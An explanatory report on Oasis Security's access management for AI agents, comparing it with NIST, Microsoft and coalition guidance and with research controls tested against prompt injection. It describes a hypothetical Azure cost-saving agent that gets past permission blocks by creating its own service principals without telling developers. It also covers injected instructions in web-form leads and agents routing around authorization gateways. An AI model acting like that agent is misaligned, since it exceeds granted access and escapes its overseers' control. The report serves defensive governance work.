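# Oasis Security's access governance for AI agents

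## Why Oasis treats AI agents differently from employees and ordinary software

Oasis Security sells software that tracks the accounts, keys and tokens computer programs use inside companies. Danny Brickman and Amit Zimerman founded it in 2022, according to Ynet News' *Oasis Security raises $120M Series B*. Brickman (2024) explained in *Oasis Security Emerges from Stealth* that they did so because machine accounts were multiplying faster than accounts for people, and companies had lost track of them. In 2025 Oasis turned to AI agents, and in July 2026 the data security company Cyera agreed to buy it, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About Cyera's Deal To Acquire Oasis Security*.

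Oasis bases its products on the claim that an AI agent is neither an employee nor an ordinary program, and that controls made for either will not contain it. Whether that is right depends on how agents differ from the programs companies already run.

### The vocabulary of access

Identity and access management (IAM) systems decide who or what may sign in and what they may do. For example, they let an accounts clerk open the payroll system but not the source code. A non-human identity (NHI) is an account or credential that software uses instead of a person, such as the key an online shop's checkout page uses to reach a payment company. A service account is an account a program uses to sign in to other systems; a nightly backup job usually has one. The nearest equivalent in Microsoft's Azure cloud is a service principal. An OAuth token is a credential that lets one application act in another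 on a user's behalf, within stated permissions. A scheduling app receives one when a user clicks "Allow" to let it read their calendar.

Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, so a program for printing invoices can read invoices and do nothing else. Standing privilege is a permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, like the office key a cleaner takes home every night. Just-in-time access is permission that a system creates when a task begins and removes when it ends. For example, a technician can open the customer database only while a repair ticket is open.

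An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides which steps to take and which tools to call to reach a goal. *AI Agents* (Dern, 2025), an essay Oasis published on 6 February 2025, distinguishes agents from workflows, following the AI company Anthropic. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps, and the program calls the model at set points, for instance to summarise each incoming complaint. An agent told to resolve a complaint might look up the order, check the refund policy and issue a refund, choosing each step as it goes.

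Before Oasis turned to AI agents, it built its business on the problems with non-human identities (NHIs). *What are Non-Human Identities?* (Zimerman, 2024) lists these problems. Developers create NHI accounts on many separate platforms, outside the IT department's procedures, and no particular person owns them. Many of their secrets last for years, and some never expire. The accounts have no second sign-in factor, such as the phone code that protects an employee's account, so a thief needs only the secret to get in. Replacing an old secret is risky because nobody may know which production systems still rely on it. In BetaNews' *The challenges of managing non-human identities*, Brickman complained that tools for privileged human accounts could not follow an NHI through its life.

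### The February 2025 essay

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the CES 2025 trade show that companies would onboard agents just as they onboard employees. Dern, who works in product marketing at Oasis, cited the remark but thought it a poor guide to managing agents, for four reasons. Agents sign in like software, with keys, tokens and managed identities (accounts whose secrets Azure manages). They often have no designated owner, since an agent may act for an application or a whole business unit. No standard process holds them to least privilege, so they accumulate permissions over time. Finally, companies routinely close the accounts of employees who resign but often have no process for doing the same when an agent's work is done.

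These are good objections to Huang's analogy, but they do much less to distinguish an agent from a service account, because Zimerman had made most of the same complaints about service accounts a year earlier. The lack of an owner and an offboarding process also reflects how companies behave, which they can change. Oasis Security's *AI Agents*, a PDF edition of the essay, recommends making a business unit or team responsible for each agent, which implies that companies can fix at least the lack of an owner.

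Dern then gave a hypothetical example. A firm deploys an agent in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, to cut its cloud bill. At first the agent can only read billing data and monitoring logs and suggest savings. The suggestions look promising, so developers let it stop or shrink virtual machines (rented computers in the cloud) that are mostly idle, and update cost reports. While setting this up, they mistakenly also let it change IAM policies, the rules on who may do what.

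The agent then runs into machines and databases that it has no permission to access. It requests more permissions from Azure's identity services, creates a new service principal and uses that account to finish the job, rather than failing or notifying the developers. The developers did not know they had given the agent the power to create accounts, so nobody wrote a clean-up step, and the service principal keeps its access after the job is done. The agent does the same at later obstacles. Eventually it starts reusing its old accounts, which is more efficient, and the security team is left with many live credentials and no good way to tell who created them or whether anyone still needs them.

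The example depends on the agent having more permissions than it needed. Dern acknowledged that with write access only to virtual machines and reports, the agent could not have changed identity permissions or raised its own. Microsoft's technical documentation lists Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy as the least permission that software acting under its own authority needs to create a service principal, and the right to stop a virtual machine does not include it. A new service principal also starts with no rights over the company's machines, so the agent would need permission to assign roles as well. Dern's explanation that managed identities let the agent create accounts without manual approval obscures these requirements, because a managed identity saves a program from storing a password but does not entitle it to create more identities.

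The surplus permission is an old kind of error that an established remedy would have prevented. A conventional cost-saving script with the same permission would have hit the locked machine, logged an error and stopped, and the surplus permission might have gone unused for years. But an agent looking for another route to its goal may find that permission and use it.

Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what the task needs, a difficulty Dern did not raise. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. *Back to the Future*, a later NIST post on the same project, warns that even an agent under strict limits may escalate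 its privileges by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding orphaned credentials, but it cites no incident. If the warning is right, it supports Oasis's case better than the Azure scenario does, because Dern's agent never had strict limits to get around.

### Employees, service accounts and agents compared

Microsoft makes a similar comparison to explain the special accounts for agents in its sign-in service, Entra ID. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, ordinary application accounts are designed for long-lived software with a known owner, whereas an agent may exist for minutes, and an automated process may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The table below combines Microsoft's comparison with those of Zimerman and Dern.

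| | Employee | Service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The IT or identity team, when someone joins | Developers, directly on each platform | Developers, business users or automated processes |
| How it signs in | Password or passkey, usually with a second factor | Key, certificate or token, with no second factor | The same machine credentials, or a token carrying a user's permissions |
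| How predictable it is | Uses judgment, within a job and its rules | Repeats the steps that a programmer wrote | Chooses steps while running, from instructions and data that vary |
| Who answers for it | The employee and a manager | Often nobody in particular | Often nobody in particular, unless the company names someone |
| How access ends | Offboarding, when the job ends | Often by neglect or not at all; some secrets never expire | No standard process, though Microsoft's agent accounts are built to be retired without leaving credentials or permissions behind |

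An agent resembles a badly kept service account in how it signs in, who is accountable for it and how its access ends. Vendors can settle some of these points by design. Microsoft's *Key concepts*, for example, assigns each agent an owner for technical matters and a sponsor who decides how long it should exist. Employees differ from both agents and service accounts in how they sign in. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a person's sign-in relies on a single body that persists between sessions and is hard to clone, while software has no equivalent.

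Agents are less predictable than service accounts. In *The Rise of the Agentic Workforce*, Brickman describes a script that has credentials to read a database. It reads the database the same way every time and will not decide to delete a table. An agent interprets a request in ordinary language and picks its tools, and it can get this wrong even with valid credentials. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) traces the problem to the instruction itself. Clicking a button grants permission in a clear and auditable way, but when a user forwards an email thread with a line of instruction on top, the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to give. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can delegate to other agents, which a service account cannot do.

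The service account in Brickman's contrast is predictable only while the intended program is using it. A thief who has the key can use the account for other purposes, which is the problem Oasis first set out to solve. An AI agent can misuse a valid credential even when no one has stolen it.

NIST's post fits this evidence better than Dern's claim that agents bring unique risks. Shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled identity systems for decades, and agents make these problems worse because they work fast and may try several routes to a goal. On that view, a company needs to repair its old controls first and then add something more for agents.

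### From users of machine accounts to a layer above them

Oasis's view of what an agent is changed during 2025. In February, Dern described agents as users of non-human identities (NHIs) and presented Oasis's existing NHI software as the solution. Dern thought it mattered less whether a company managed its agents as human or non-human than whether it could see and control what they did. In June, after the identity industry's Identiverse conference, Dern (2025) put even more weight on continuity in *Three frontiers, one challenge*, arguing that agents still depended on the service principals, managed identities and access keys that identity teams had dealt with for years.

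Dern gave three everyday examples. In the first, a customer asks a support chatbot where an order is. The bot fetches past tickets using a long-lived database password, sends the text to a language model using a second secret, and stores a customer mood score in the sales database using a third. In the second, a marketing team pastes a model's access key into Salesforce's Copilot, where it stays permanently, and within weeks five more applications are using the same key. In the third, a product manager clicks "Allow" for an add-on from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which can then pull emails, customer records and call transcripts into its own systems. The manager's employer sees a single entry in a consent log.

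None of these three scenarios requires an agent in the strict sense. The chatbot follows a fixed sequence, so it is a workflow under the definition Dern had adopted in February. In the other two, a person hands over the key or clicks the button. All three involve a language model and careless handling of credentials, and software for managing NHIs was a reasonable response.

By 6 November, Oasis's reply had changed. Shelef (2025), in *What is Agentic Access Management?*, called agents a new layer above non-human identities (NHIs) and held that NHI management alone could not govern them. Oasis uses the name Agentic Access Management (AAM) both for governing AI agents and the identities they use and for the product it announced that month. It had published a governance model, the AAM Framework, two days before the post. Shelef, the company's chief architect, placed agents in a "synthetic middle"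 because they are prompted like a user and automated like software. He argued that companies trust employees because they train them, watch them and hold them to account, and trust applications because developers test them through a disciplined process. In his view, an agent has earned neither kind of trust, and one bad judgment can take effect at scale in live systems. Tests before release can cover only some of the instructions that people will later type.

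Oasis is inconsistent about whether agents are non-human identities (NHIs) or actors that use them. A 2025 Oasis Security product brief lists agents among NHIs, but its next sentence describes them as sitting on top of a web of accounts and using NHIs to reach data. A later page, Oasis Security's *Identity Security Built for AI Agents and Non-Human Identities*, also lists agents as NHIs. Oasis Security's *Agentic Access Management (AAM)* instead distinguishes NHI governance, which covers the identities, from AAM, which covers "the actors that use them". Brickman uses both descriptions in one article, treating agents as a third category beside humans and machines but also calling them "AI non-human identities".

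The confusion comes from using one word for both a program and the account it signs in with. The cost-saving agent in Azure is a program, and the service principals it leaves behind are accounts. The two descriptions are compatible once programs and accounts are distinguished, but "a layer above" is then less new than it sounds, because a backup script also sits above its service account. The script never needed separate governance because its code determined what it would do. An agent's model chooses its steps, which is the technical reason for treating it differently. The February essay already gave that reason, but by November Oasis had drawn a different conclusion from it and had a product that matched.

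The mixing also affects how to read growth figures. Brickman writes that AI NHIs are growing four to six times faster than human identities across the Fortune 500. That figure counts accounts, and Dern's single chatbot used three accounts.

### Two meanings of intent

Dern's list of ways agents differ from employees begins with the claim that agents "don't have intent". Dern explained that they execute tasks from logic and objectives, without human reasoning. Oasis updated its page in March 2026, but the wording dates from at least March 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reprinted the essay with the same words. Nine months after the essay first appeared, Oasis announced a product that starts by reading an agent's intent. *Introducing Oasis Agentic Access Management* defines this intent as a structured record of the resource, operation, scope and purpose of the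 agent's request.

Under these definitions, Oasis can hold both positions. In the February sense, intent is a state of mind, such as a court considers when deciding whether someone did damage on purpose. In the November sense, it is a description of a request, which doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. Dern had accepted that agents have objectives, and an entry for "purpose" requires little more than that.

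Oasis's language is looser than this. Shelef writes that agents "interpret intent", which must mean the user's intent, but also that AAM converts "agent intent" into controls. The user's intent and the agent's can differ. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, distinguishes what the agent intended from what the user intended it to do, and calls mapping a user's intent to the right permissions an active area of research.

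Purpose is the hardest of the four entries to fill in reliably. Software can usually take the resource, the operation and the scope from the request itself, but the purpose has to come from the user's instruction, which may be vague, or from the agent's plan, which may be mistaken or may follow text that an attacker planted in a document. Even accurate entries would not always justify access. If the Azure agent had filed such a record when it made its first service principal, the record would have listed the company's directory of accounts as the resource, creating an account as the operation and lowering the cloud bill as the purpose. The developers would still have wanted the request refused, although every entry was true.

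A company can refuse that request with a rule that agents may not create accounts, regardless of purpose. Purpose matters in harder cases, where the same operation is acceptable for one task but not for another. The method for handling those cases is unsettled. Booth and colleagues were still asking in February 2026 how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and the web page for the same NIST project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as soliciting comments.

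## How Oasis would create, assign and retire an agent's access

Before an agent makes any request, a company can control which accounts exist, who is responsible for them and when they end. These lifecycle controls are the older half of what Oasis sells. They still matter with the product it announced in November 2025 because an agent that repeats a task may keep one account instead of receiving a new one each time, as Shelef explained.

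### NHI Provisioning

Oasis Security launched NHI Provisioning on 28 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a security trade show (Oasis Security, 2025). NHI Provisioning handles machine accounts of every kind, so a backup script's account goes through the same steps as an agent's. Zaguri (2025), in *Introducing Oasis NHI Provisioning*, used an Azure service principal as the example.

A developer or application owner requests an account through Oasis's own interface, ServiceNow (a ticketing system) or Terraform (a tool for describing cloud resources in code). An administrator reviews and approves the request. Within minutes, Oasis creates the account in the customer's identity provider (the system that holds accounts and checks sign-ins) and labels it "created by Oasis".

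If the account needs a secret, an Oasis program called Outpost generates one and puts it in the customer's vault, a secure store for keys and passwords. Outpost runs inside the customer's own cloud and, according to Zaguri, exchanges only control messages and metadata with Oasis, never permissions, keys or secrets. An attacker who broke into Oasis's servers should therefore find no customer secrets there, but might still send Outpost a false instruction to create an account. Zaguri does not explain how Outpost checks its instructions.

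Each new account gets a person or group as its owner. At this stage, the company also sets rules for rotating the secret (replacing it on a schedule), removing the account and handling the owner's departure. These steps respond to Zimerman's complaints about accounts with no owner and secrets with no end date. Recording an owner and a purpose at the start is much easier than reconstructing them years later.

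The administrator still has to judge how much access to grant. According to *Govern the Mix* (Dern, 2025), Oasis uses policy packs to match an account's permissions to its intended use. That should work well for a backup job, but less well for an agent, whose intended use is uncertain.

### Accounts with and without a stored secret

The company also chooses between an account with a stored secret and a federated identity, which has none. A program with a stored secret presents it to sign in, and anyone who copies the secret can do the same until someone replaces it. A program with a federated identity signs in to a system by presenting fresh proof from another system that the first one trusts.

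Microsoft's *Workload identity federation* gives the example of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software developers. An administrator configures Entra ID to trust tokens that GitHub issues for a particular code repository. When a job runs, it requests a token from GitHub and sends it to Microsoft. Microsoft checks the token against the trust relationship and issues its own access token, which the job uses to publish a web app to Azure. The job doesn't need a stored Microsoft password or key. Programs running inside Azure can use managed identities instead.

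Dern recommended managed identities where a platform supports them and federation for outside services that accept it. Where neither is possible, Oasis would supply a short-lived, regularly rotated key with narrow permissions. Some suppliers accept only keys, and some old or offline systems cannot use anything newer, so Dern expected most companies to use a mix of methods for years. One of Dern's seven rules for the remaining secrets is to rehearse the emergency shut-off, so that the company knows how long it takes to disable a key and recover.

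Moving a program off a stored secret can break it, especially if other programs share the secret without anyone knowing. Oasis first maps every program that uses the secret, then lets the old and new credentials work at the same time, and automatically reverses the change if something fails. This procedure is sensible, but it depends on the map being complete.

Zaguri calls every identity made through NHI Provisioning "secure by design", which overstates their security. Federation removes the risk that someone steals a stored secret, but it does not limit what the legitimate program does once it has signed in. For example, Dern's Azure agent misused its access even though it used managed identities.

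### The AAM Framework

Oasis Security's *The Agentic Access Management Framework* (2025) extends these controls from single accounts to a company's whole use of AI agents. The framework has seven parts, and the table gives one control for each, mostly from Oasis Security's later guide to AAM. The MCP servers in the table are programs that offer tools or data to AI applications through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

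| Part of the framework | One control |
|---|---|
| Discovery and inventory | List every agent, with who can reach it and which accounts it uses to reach other systems |
| Ownership and accountability | Give each AI identity a human owner, and name a new one when that person leaves or changes jobs |
| Credential lifecycle and hygiene | Stop agents from borrowing employees' credentials |
| Access security and risk management | Cap how often an agent may call a service |
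| Vendor and service trust management | Check how an AI provider or MCP server handles data before connecting to it |
| Monitoring and threat detection | Keep logs that nobody can alter, and flag unusual access |
| Risk management and continuous improvement | Measure what share of identities have an owner and how long repairs take |

Oasis tells companies to start by listing their existing agents and giving each one an owner. Much of its framework is established practice for service accounts. Its check on AI providers goes further than NHI Provisioning, because managing a credential well does not protect data once an outside service has received it.

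Oasis published a self-assessment with the framework. A company answers ten multiple-choice questions in about five minutes and receives a maturity stage and a list of priorities. The result is coarse, because ten questions cover the framework's seven parts. It also depends on what the person answering knows, so a security manager who has never heard of the marketing team's agents will rate the company's inventory too highly. The test may be more useful for starting a discussion with senior management, which is partly why Todd Dufour, an identity executive quoted in Oasis's press release for the framework, valued it.

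Oasis made the framework with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and a group of chief information security officers (CISOs). The press release names only one CISO, Caleb Tennis of Sequoia. Sequoia is also an investor in Oasis, as Oasis Security (2025) stated when it launched its product 15 days later.

The press release calls the framework "vendor-neutral", which Security Buzz's *Oasis Launches Framework for Agentic Access Management* took to mean that it applies regardless of which tools a company already uses. The label is fair in that sense, because none of the controls in the table requires an Oasis product. A firm with five agents could manage several of these controls in a spreadsheet.

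But the framework's publishers had a commercial interest in it. Nine days after its release, *How to discover, map, and secure AI Identities* (Stone, 2025) presented the same seven parts as the basis of Oasis's product. Oasis therefore sells something to fill each gap that a company finds with the self-assessment.

That interest may also have influenced what the framework covers. Diana Kelley, CISO at Noma Security, which sells AI security software, told Security Buzz that the problem goes beyond identity management. Kelley wanted companies to stage attacks on their own agents and verify where their models came from, neither of which is among the framework's seven parts. Noma has its own interest in saying so, but Oasis concedes that identity is only part of the problem. Its guide describes AAM as the identity layer of agent security, separate from defences against prompt injection, in which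 an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads.

### Which controls would have stopped the Azure agent

Developers gave Dern's cost-saving agent too much permission. It used the excess permission to create accounts, which stayed open after the work was done.

Least privilege would have prevented the trouble at the first step. NHI Provisioning could have helped enforce it, since an administrator might have asked why a cost-saving tool needed to change IAM policies. But the developers in the story were adding permissions to an agent that already had an account, and Zaguri describes approval only for new accounts. In its guide, Oasis tells companies to track later permission changes, but someone has to read the resulting record in time.

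At the second step, the agent went straight to Azure without submitting a request for approval. Dern wrote that Oasis would "block unauthorized privilege escalation", but then described it only as detecting the attempt and raising an alert. By the time someone responds, the agent may have finished the job with its new account.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends stronger control at this step, with separate roles or tools for reading and writing and extra approval for high-impact actions such as changing privileges. The approval requirement would have made the agent wait for a person, even though the developers had mistakenly given it the surplus permission.

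Oasis's controls would have helped most at the third step. Its scans look for new machine accounts, and the agent's service principals would have stood out because they lacked the "created by Oasis" label. The security team could then have given each one an owner and an expiry date. This would have kept the accounts from piling up, but the agent would already have created and used some of them.

Retiring an account also takes judgment. *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* (Glozshtein, 2024) defines an orphaned identity as one that is no longer in use but is still enabled and has active permissions. An account inactive for eleven months fits that definition unless it belongs to a job that runs once a year. If the company sets an end date when it creates the account, it does not have to guess whether the account is still in use. When an agent creates an account by itself,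 Oasis can set the end date only after finding the account.

### Agents that nobody registered

Employees can also bypass the approval process, like the product manager in Dern's example who clicked "Allow" for an AI add-on. *AI agent discovery*, documentation from Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes the same route. It also covers agents that teams build inside platforms their company already uses, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

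Oasis lists "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff adopt without the IT department's oversight, first among the five recurring problems in its framework post. It said in its November product announcement that teams often connect agents through OAuth tokens or by reusing a person's access, and that identity teams cannot see these connections. An approval process does nothing about these agents, and a strict one may lead impatient employees to create more of them.

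According to Stone, Oasis's software continuously looks for agents in cloud services and on local machines, then maps the credentials they use and the systems they can reach. It gives each agent a risk score that takes into account whether the agent has powerful permissions or handles sensitive data, whether its owner has left and whether its activity looks unusual. The software also suggests an owner. Stone's examples include a locally run agent with an overused key for the design tool Figma, which no approval form would have revealed.

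Stone claims that Oasis discovers "every AI service and agent" but gives no figures for how many it misses. *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See*, a post by another security vendor, Obsidian Security, explains why some are hard to find. Connection logs record many agents that employees link to services such as Google Workspace. Network monitoring catches others when they contact a known AI provider, but it misses agents on personal devices, home networks and personal accounts.

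Oasis starts from credentials, which avoids some of this difficulty. An agent on a home computer still needs a credential to open the company's sales database, and the database can record when that credential is used. However, if the agent uses an employee's login, the record may show only the employee. If an employee pastes customer data into a personal chatbot account, the chatbot needs no company credential, so identity software has little to detect.

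Discovery also happens after the agent has gained access, so the delay between the two matters. A company can rely less on discovery by restricting who may create machine accounts and which outside apps employees may connect. These restrictions make the approval process harder to avoid, but the company will have to answer requests quickly if it wants employees to use it.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's version

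The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), approved on 20 March, covers many of the same topics. The coalition is a project of OASIS Open, a standards consortium separate from Oasis Security, as OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) explains. The paper's contributors came from companies including IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta and Cisco. Several of these companies sell identity systems, so they too gain from the paper's advice to extend existing systems and avoid separate ones for agents, but the paper does not outline one company's product.

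Both documents call for companies to register their agents, record who owns them, prefer short-lived credentials, keep logs that nobody can alter and revoke access when an agent retires. Both start with finding the agents, but the Coalition for Secure AI leaves automated discovery of new or changed agents to the last of its three phases, although it calls such discovery essential to keep companies from slipping back. Oasis wants continuous discovery from the start, which makes more sense where any employee can connect an agent in a minute.

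The coalition separates an agent's own permissions from those a user delegates to it, and wants each token to identify both. When one agent passes work to another, the second must not receive more access than the delegating person or system has. If someone revokes access at one point in the chain, everything further down should lose it too. Oasis's launch post mentions that agents delegate tasks, but neither the post nor the later guide sets rules like these.

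The coalition's paper also addresses a threat that Oasis's two descriptions leave out, which is that an attacker could replace an agent's approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. The paper therefore ties a higher-risk agent's identity to a signed record of its code and model. A check confirms that the running version matches this record before the agent may take high-impact actions.

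Its controls become stricter as an agent grows more capable and its work more sensitive. A bot that answers public questions needs registration, basic logging and a narrow, short-lived account. An agent that administers systems is in the strictest group, where a person should approve high-impact actions. Under that rule, the Azure agent would have needed approval at its second step. The paper's main example is an agent that processes invoices. A sample rule lets it make a payment for an accounts-payable analyst only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. The example is hypothetical, and neither the coalition nor Oasis reports testing its model in a working company.

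Oasis gives more attention to ordinary administration than the coalition's paper does. The coalition's registry has a field for an agent's owner, but the paper has no procedure for when that person leaves. The paper suggests cautious defaults, such as read-only access, for agents from outside the company. Oasis also asks companies to vet the supplier and keep reviewing it. It includes usage quotas too, which can limit the bill if someone steals a key to a paid AI model.

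## How the Agentic Access Management product decides what an agent may do

The AAM product, which Oasis announced on 19 November 2025, decides for each request whether an agent should use its account. A company that has registered an agent, given it an owner and limited its account may still not know this. AAM sits between AI agents and the systems they use, such as customer databases and cloud services. It supplies access for one task and then withdraws it, so agents that go through it need no lasting credentials of their own for those systems. Shelef said this changes what companies govern, from accounts that last for years to sessions that last seconds or minutes.

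### From request to permission

AAM first interprets the agent's request, which Oasis Security says can be a user's prompt, a tool call or a plan of several actions. AAM turns the request into the record of resource, operation, scope and purpose that Oasis now calls intent. A language model does at least part of this work. Oasis called the step "LLM-driven" in its press release and described a mix of "built-in logic and AI" on its product page, *Oasis Agentic Access Management*.

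A policy engine then compares the record with rules the company has set. Oasis calls this step deterministic, meaning the same record always gets the same result. Its sample rules block destructive actions in Databricks (a data platform), give agents read-only access to production databases, and require a person to approve any change to customer records. A screenshot on the product page shows a developer's coding agent requesting read access to tables in Databricks. A rule lets developers read production databases, but the session is marked as highly privileged, and an administrator also approves it.

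If the answer is yes, AAM creates an identity with only the permissions the task needs and removes that identity when the task ends. This applies just-in-time access to the account itself as well as to its permissions. Oasis claims that these identities have no standing privileges, but Shelef does not explain whether the persistent accounts used for repeated tasks keep their permissions between runs, so it is unclear whether the claim covers them.

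Finally, AAM records the whole chain: the person, the agent, the prompt, the intent, the policy, the identity, the actions and the results.

### The marketing example

Oasis illustrates the product with an example in which Liam Rodriguez, a marketing employee, asks ChatGPT to follow up with all the leads (potential customers) from a third-quarter campaign and to "draft personalized emails" for them. The agent has to read the leads in Salesforce, which holds the company's customer records, and send the messages through SendGrid, an email delivery service.

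| | Without AAM | With AAM |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Salesforce | Read or change any record the connected account can reach | Read the leads from that campaign |
| Access to SendGrid | Send email to anyone | Send email to those leads |
| Duration | Often until someone remembers to revoke the OAuth token | Until the session ends |
| Log | No clear record of who approved the access or what the agent did | Rodriguez, ChatGPT, AAM and the permission used in each system |

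The left-hand column describes a company with poor controls. A careful administrator could already give the agent a Salesforce account that only reads leads, but would find it much harder to narrow that account to one campaign, for a few minutes, every time somebody typed a prompt. AAM's contribution is to automate that narrowing.

With the broad token, an agent that makes a mistake could overwrite customer records or email every contact the company has. With AAM, the same mistake should affect only the campaign's leads, and Salesforce should refuse any change to their records. But the limits can also interrupt ordinary work. If the agent tried to note in Salesforce that it had emailed each lead, Oasis's sample rule on customer records would hold the request until a person approved it.

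The log would help an investigator a great deal because AAM ties each session to a separate identity and to the prompt behind it, so the agent's actions do not appear under Rodriguez's name alone. Oasis Security also suggests that companies struggle to tell why an agent acted as it did. The log helps only partly with this, because its intent entry records how AAM interpreted the request. An investigator can learn from it why AAM granted access, but the agent may have had another reason for what it did next.

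### Misreading the request

Oasis does not discuss an ambiguity in the example. Rodriguez asked for drafts, but AAM recorded his intent as including permission to send. Although "follow up" supports that reading, a marketer who expected to check the drafts first would find the emails already sent. A rule allowing marketing agents to email campaign leads would not catch the error, because the request complies with that rule.

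Only the policy check is deterministic. If the language model interprets the same prompt differently on two days, the policy engine receives different records and may return different decisions. If the model takes "Q3" to mean the calendar quarter when the company uses a different financial year, AAM will grant access to the wrong leads even though every rule worked correctly. Nobody has reported this as a failure of AAM. It is an inference from the design, as are the other weaknesses discussed below.

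An attacker could also try to influence how AAM interprets intent. Leads often come from web forms, so a stranger could use the comments box to tell the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. This text cannot widen the access if AAM works out the intent from Rodriguez's prompt alone, before the agent reads any leads. But if AAM works it out from a tool call the agent makes after reading them, the recorded intent may be the attacker's, and only the company's rules could then block the request. Oasis accepts prompts, tool calls and plans as inputs, but its launch post does not explain which one prevails when they conflict.

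### How narrow a permission can be

Someone or something has to restrict the agent to one campaign's leads. Many systems offer only broad categories of permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of an OAuth permission that lets an agent call a transfer function but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An OAuth extension can include such details, but each call then needs its own permission.

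The same problem could arise with SendGrid. If its permission covers sending email in general, an agent with a two-minute credential can send a lot of email to anyone before the credential expires. A broker that makes the calls on the agent's behalf could check each recipient first. Shelef mentions brokering connections without showing the agent the credential, which would make such a check possible. Oasis Security's *Stateless MCP is Simpler, Identity is More Complex Than Ever* instead recommends that intent determine the scope of the credential and that the target system enforce that scope. A target system such as Salesforce or SendGrid then never has to interpret anyone's purpose, but the permission can be no narrower than the categories that system offers. The launch post does not specify which method enforces the limit on recipients.

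Neither method controls what the emails contain. An agent allowed to write to 200 leads could send one lead's details to the other 199.

### Agents that take another route

AAM can decide only on requests that reach it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine and tested it with two existing agent programs. When their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web stayed on, the model bypassed the gateway and used those tools to carry out the sensitive action. Rodriguez's agent could bypass AAM in a similar way if his old OAuth token still worked. A company that installs AAM therefore also has to find and revoke the access its agents already have.

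Oasis Security's *Oasis x Cursor* (2025), published on 22 December, announced a partnership with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The partnership uses Cursor's hooks, which are scripts the editor runs at set moments. A hook can run just before the agent calls a tool on an MCP server, and its output determines whether the call goes ahead. Oasis proposes using hooks to allow only approved MCP servers, require approval for work on production systems, block dangerous commands and check outgoing data for secrets.

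The sample script that Oasis published does none of this. It sends the user's email address, the tool's name and its input to a logging address in the background. It always returns "allow", even when a small program it depends on is missing and it skips the logging. Oasis presents the script as a demonstration and explains that a production version could return a refusal. The script covers only MCP calls, so an agent that reached a database by typing a command would not trigger it. Its settings are in a file in the developer's home folder. The developer, or an agent with access to that folder, could presumably edit the file unless the company locks it.

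### The power of the broker

To create a temporary identity in Salesforce, AAM or a program working for it needs permission to create identities and assign rights there. Requests may arrive at any hour, so it probably needs that permission all the time. Many agents would then no longer have standing privileges, but the one broker that creates their identities would have considerable standing privileges itself.

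This may still be a good trade-off. A security team can guard and monitor one broker more easily than hundreds of forgotten tokens, and the broker does not have to follow instructions in a customer's email. But an attacker who took over the broker could create identities in every connected system. Kodathala concedes that anyone who fully compromises the gateway's host defeats that design too, though it keeps the policies and secrets on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Oasis's launch post does not describe what permissions AAM itself holds. A customer could reduce the danger by restricting which roles the broker may assign, so that it could never create an administrator.

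### Experiments on similar controls

Several researchers have built controls that resemble parts of AAM and measured how well they work. None of them tested Oasis's product.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules. The model reads the user's task and a list of available tools, then specifies which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If so, the new rules need approval.

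Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

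*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to AAM's design. The agent declares an intent from a fixed list, a policy engine checks the request against rules written in advance, and an approved request receives a short-lived token. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Each token also refers to the log entry for the decision that produced it, so the two are hard to separate later.

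Suresh and Gao do not trust the declared intent, because an attacker may have influenced the model that produced it. They also check where sensitive details came from, so the agent may pay a recipient named in the user's instructions, but not one named only in a document that the company has marked as untrusted.

They ran AGENTCAP on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, and ran Progent on the same cases for comparison.

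| Control and agent model | Attack success without and with the control | Tasks completed under attack without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, GPT-4o, tested by Suresh and Gao | 45.6% and about 5% | 73.6% and 59.6% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |

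When there was no attack, AGENTCAP lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 points for GPT-5.4.

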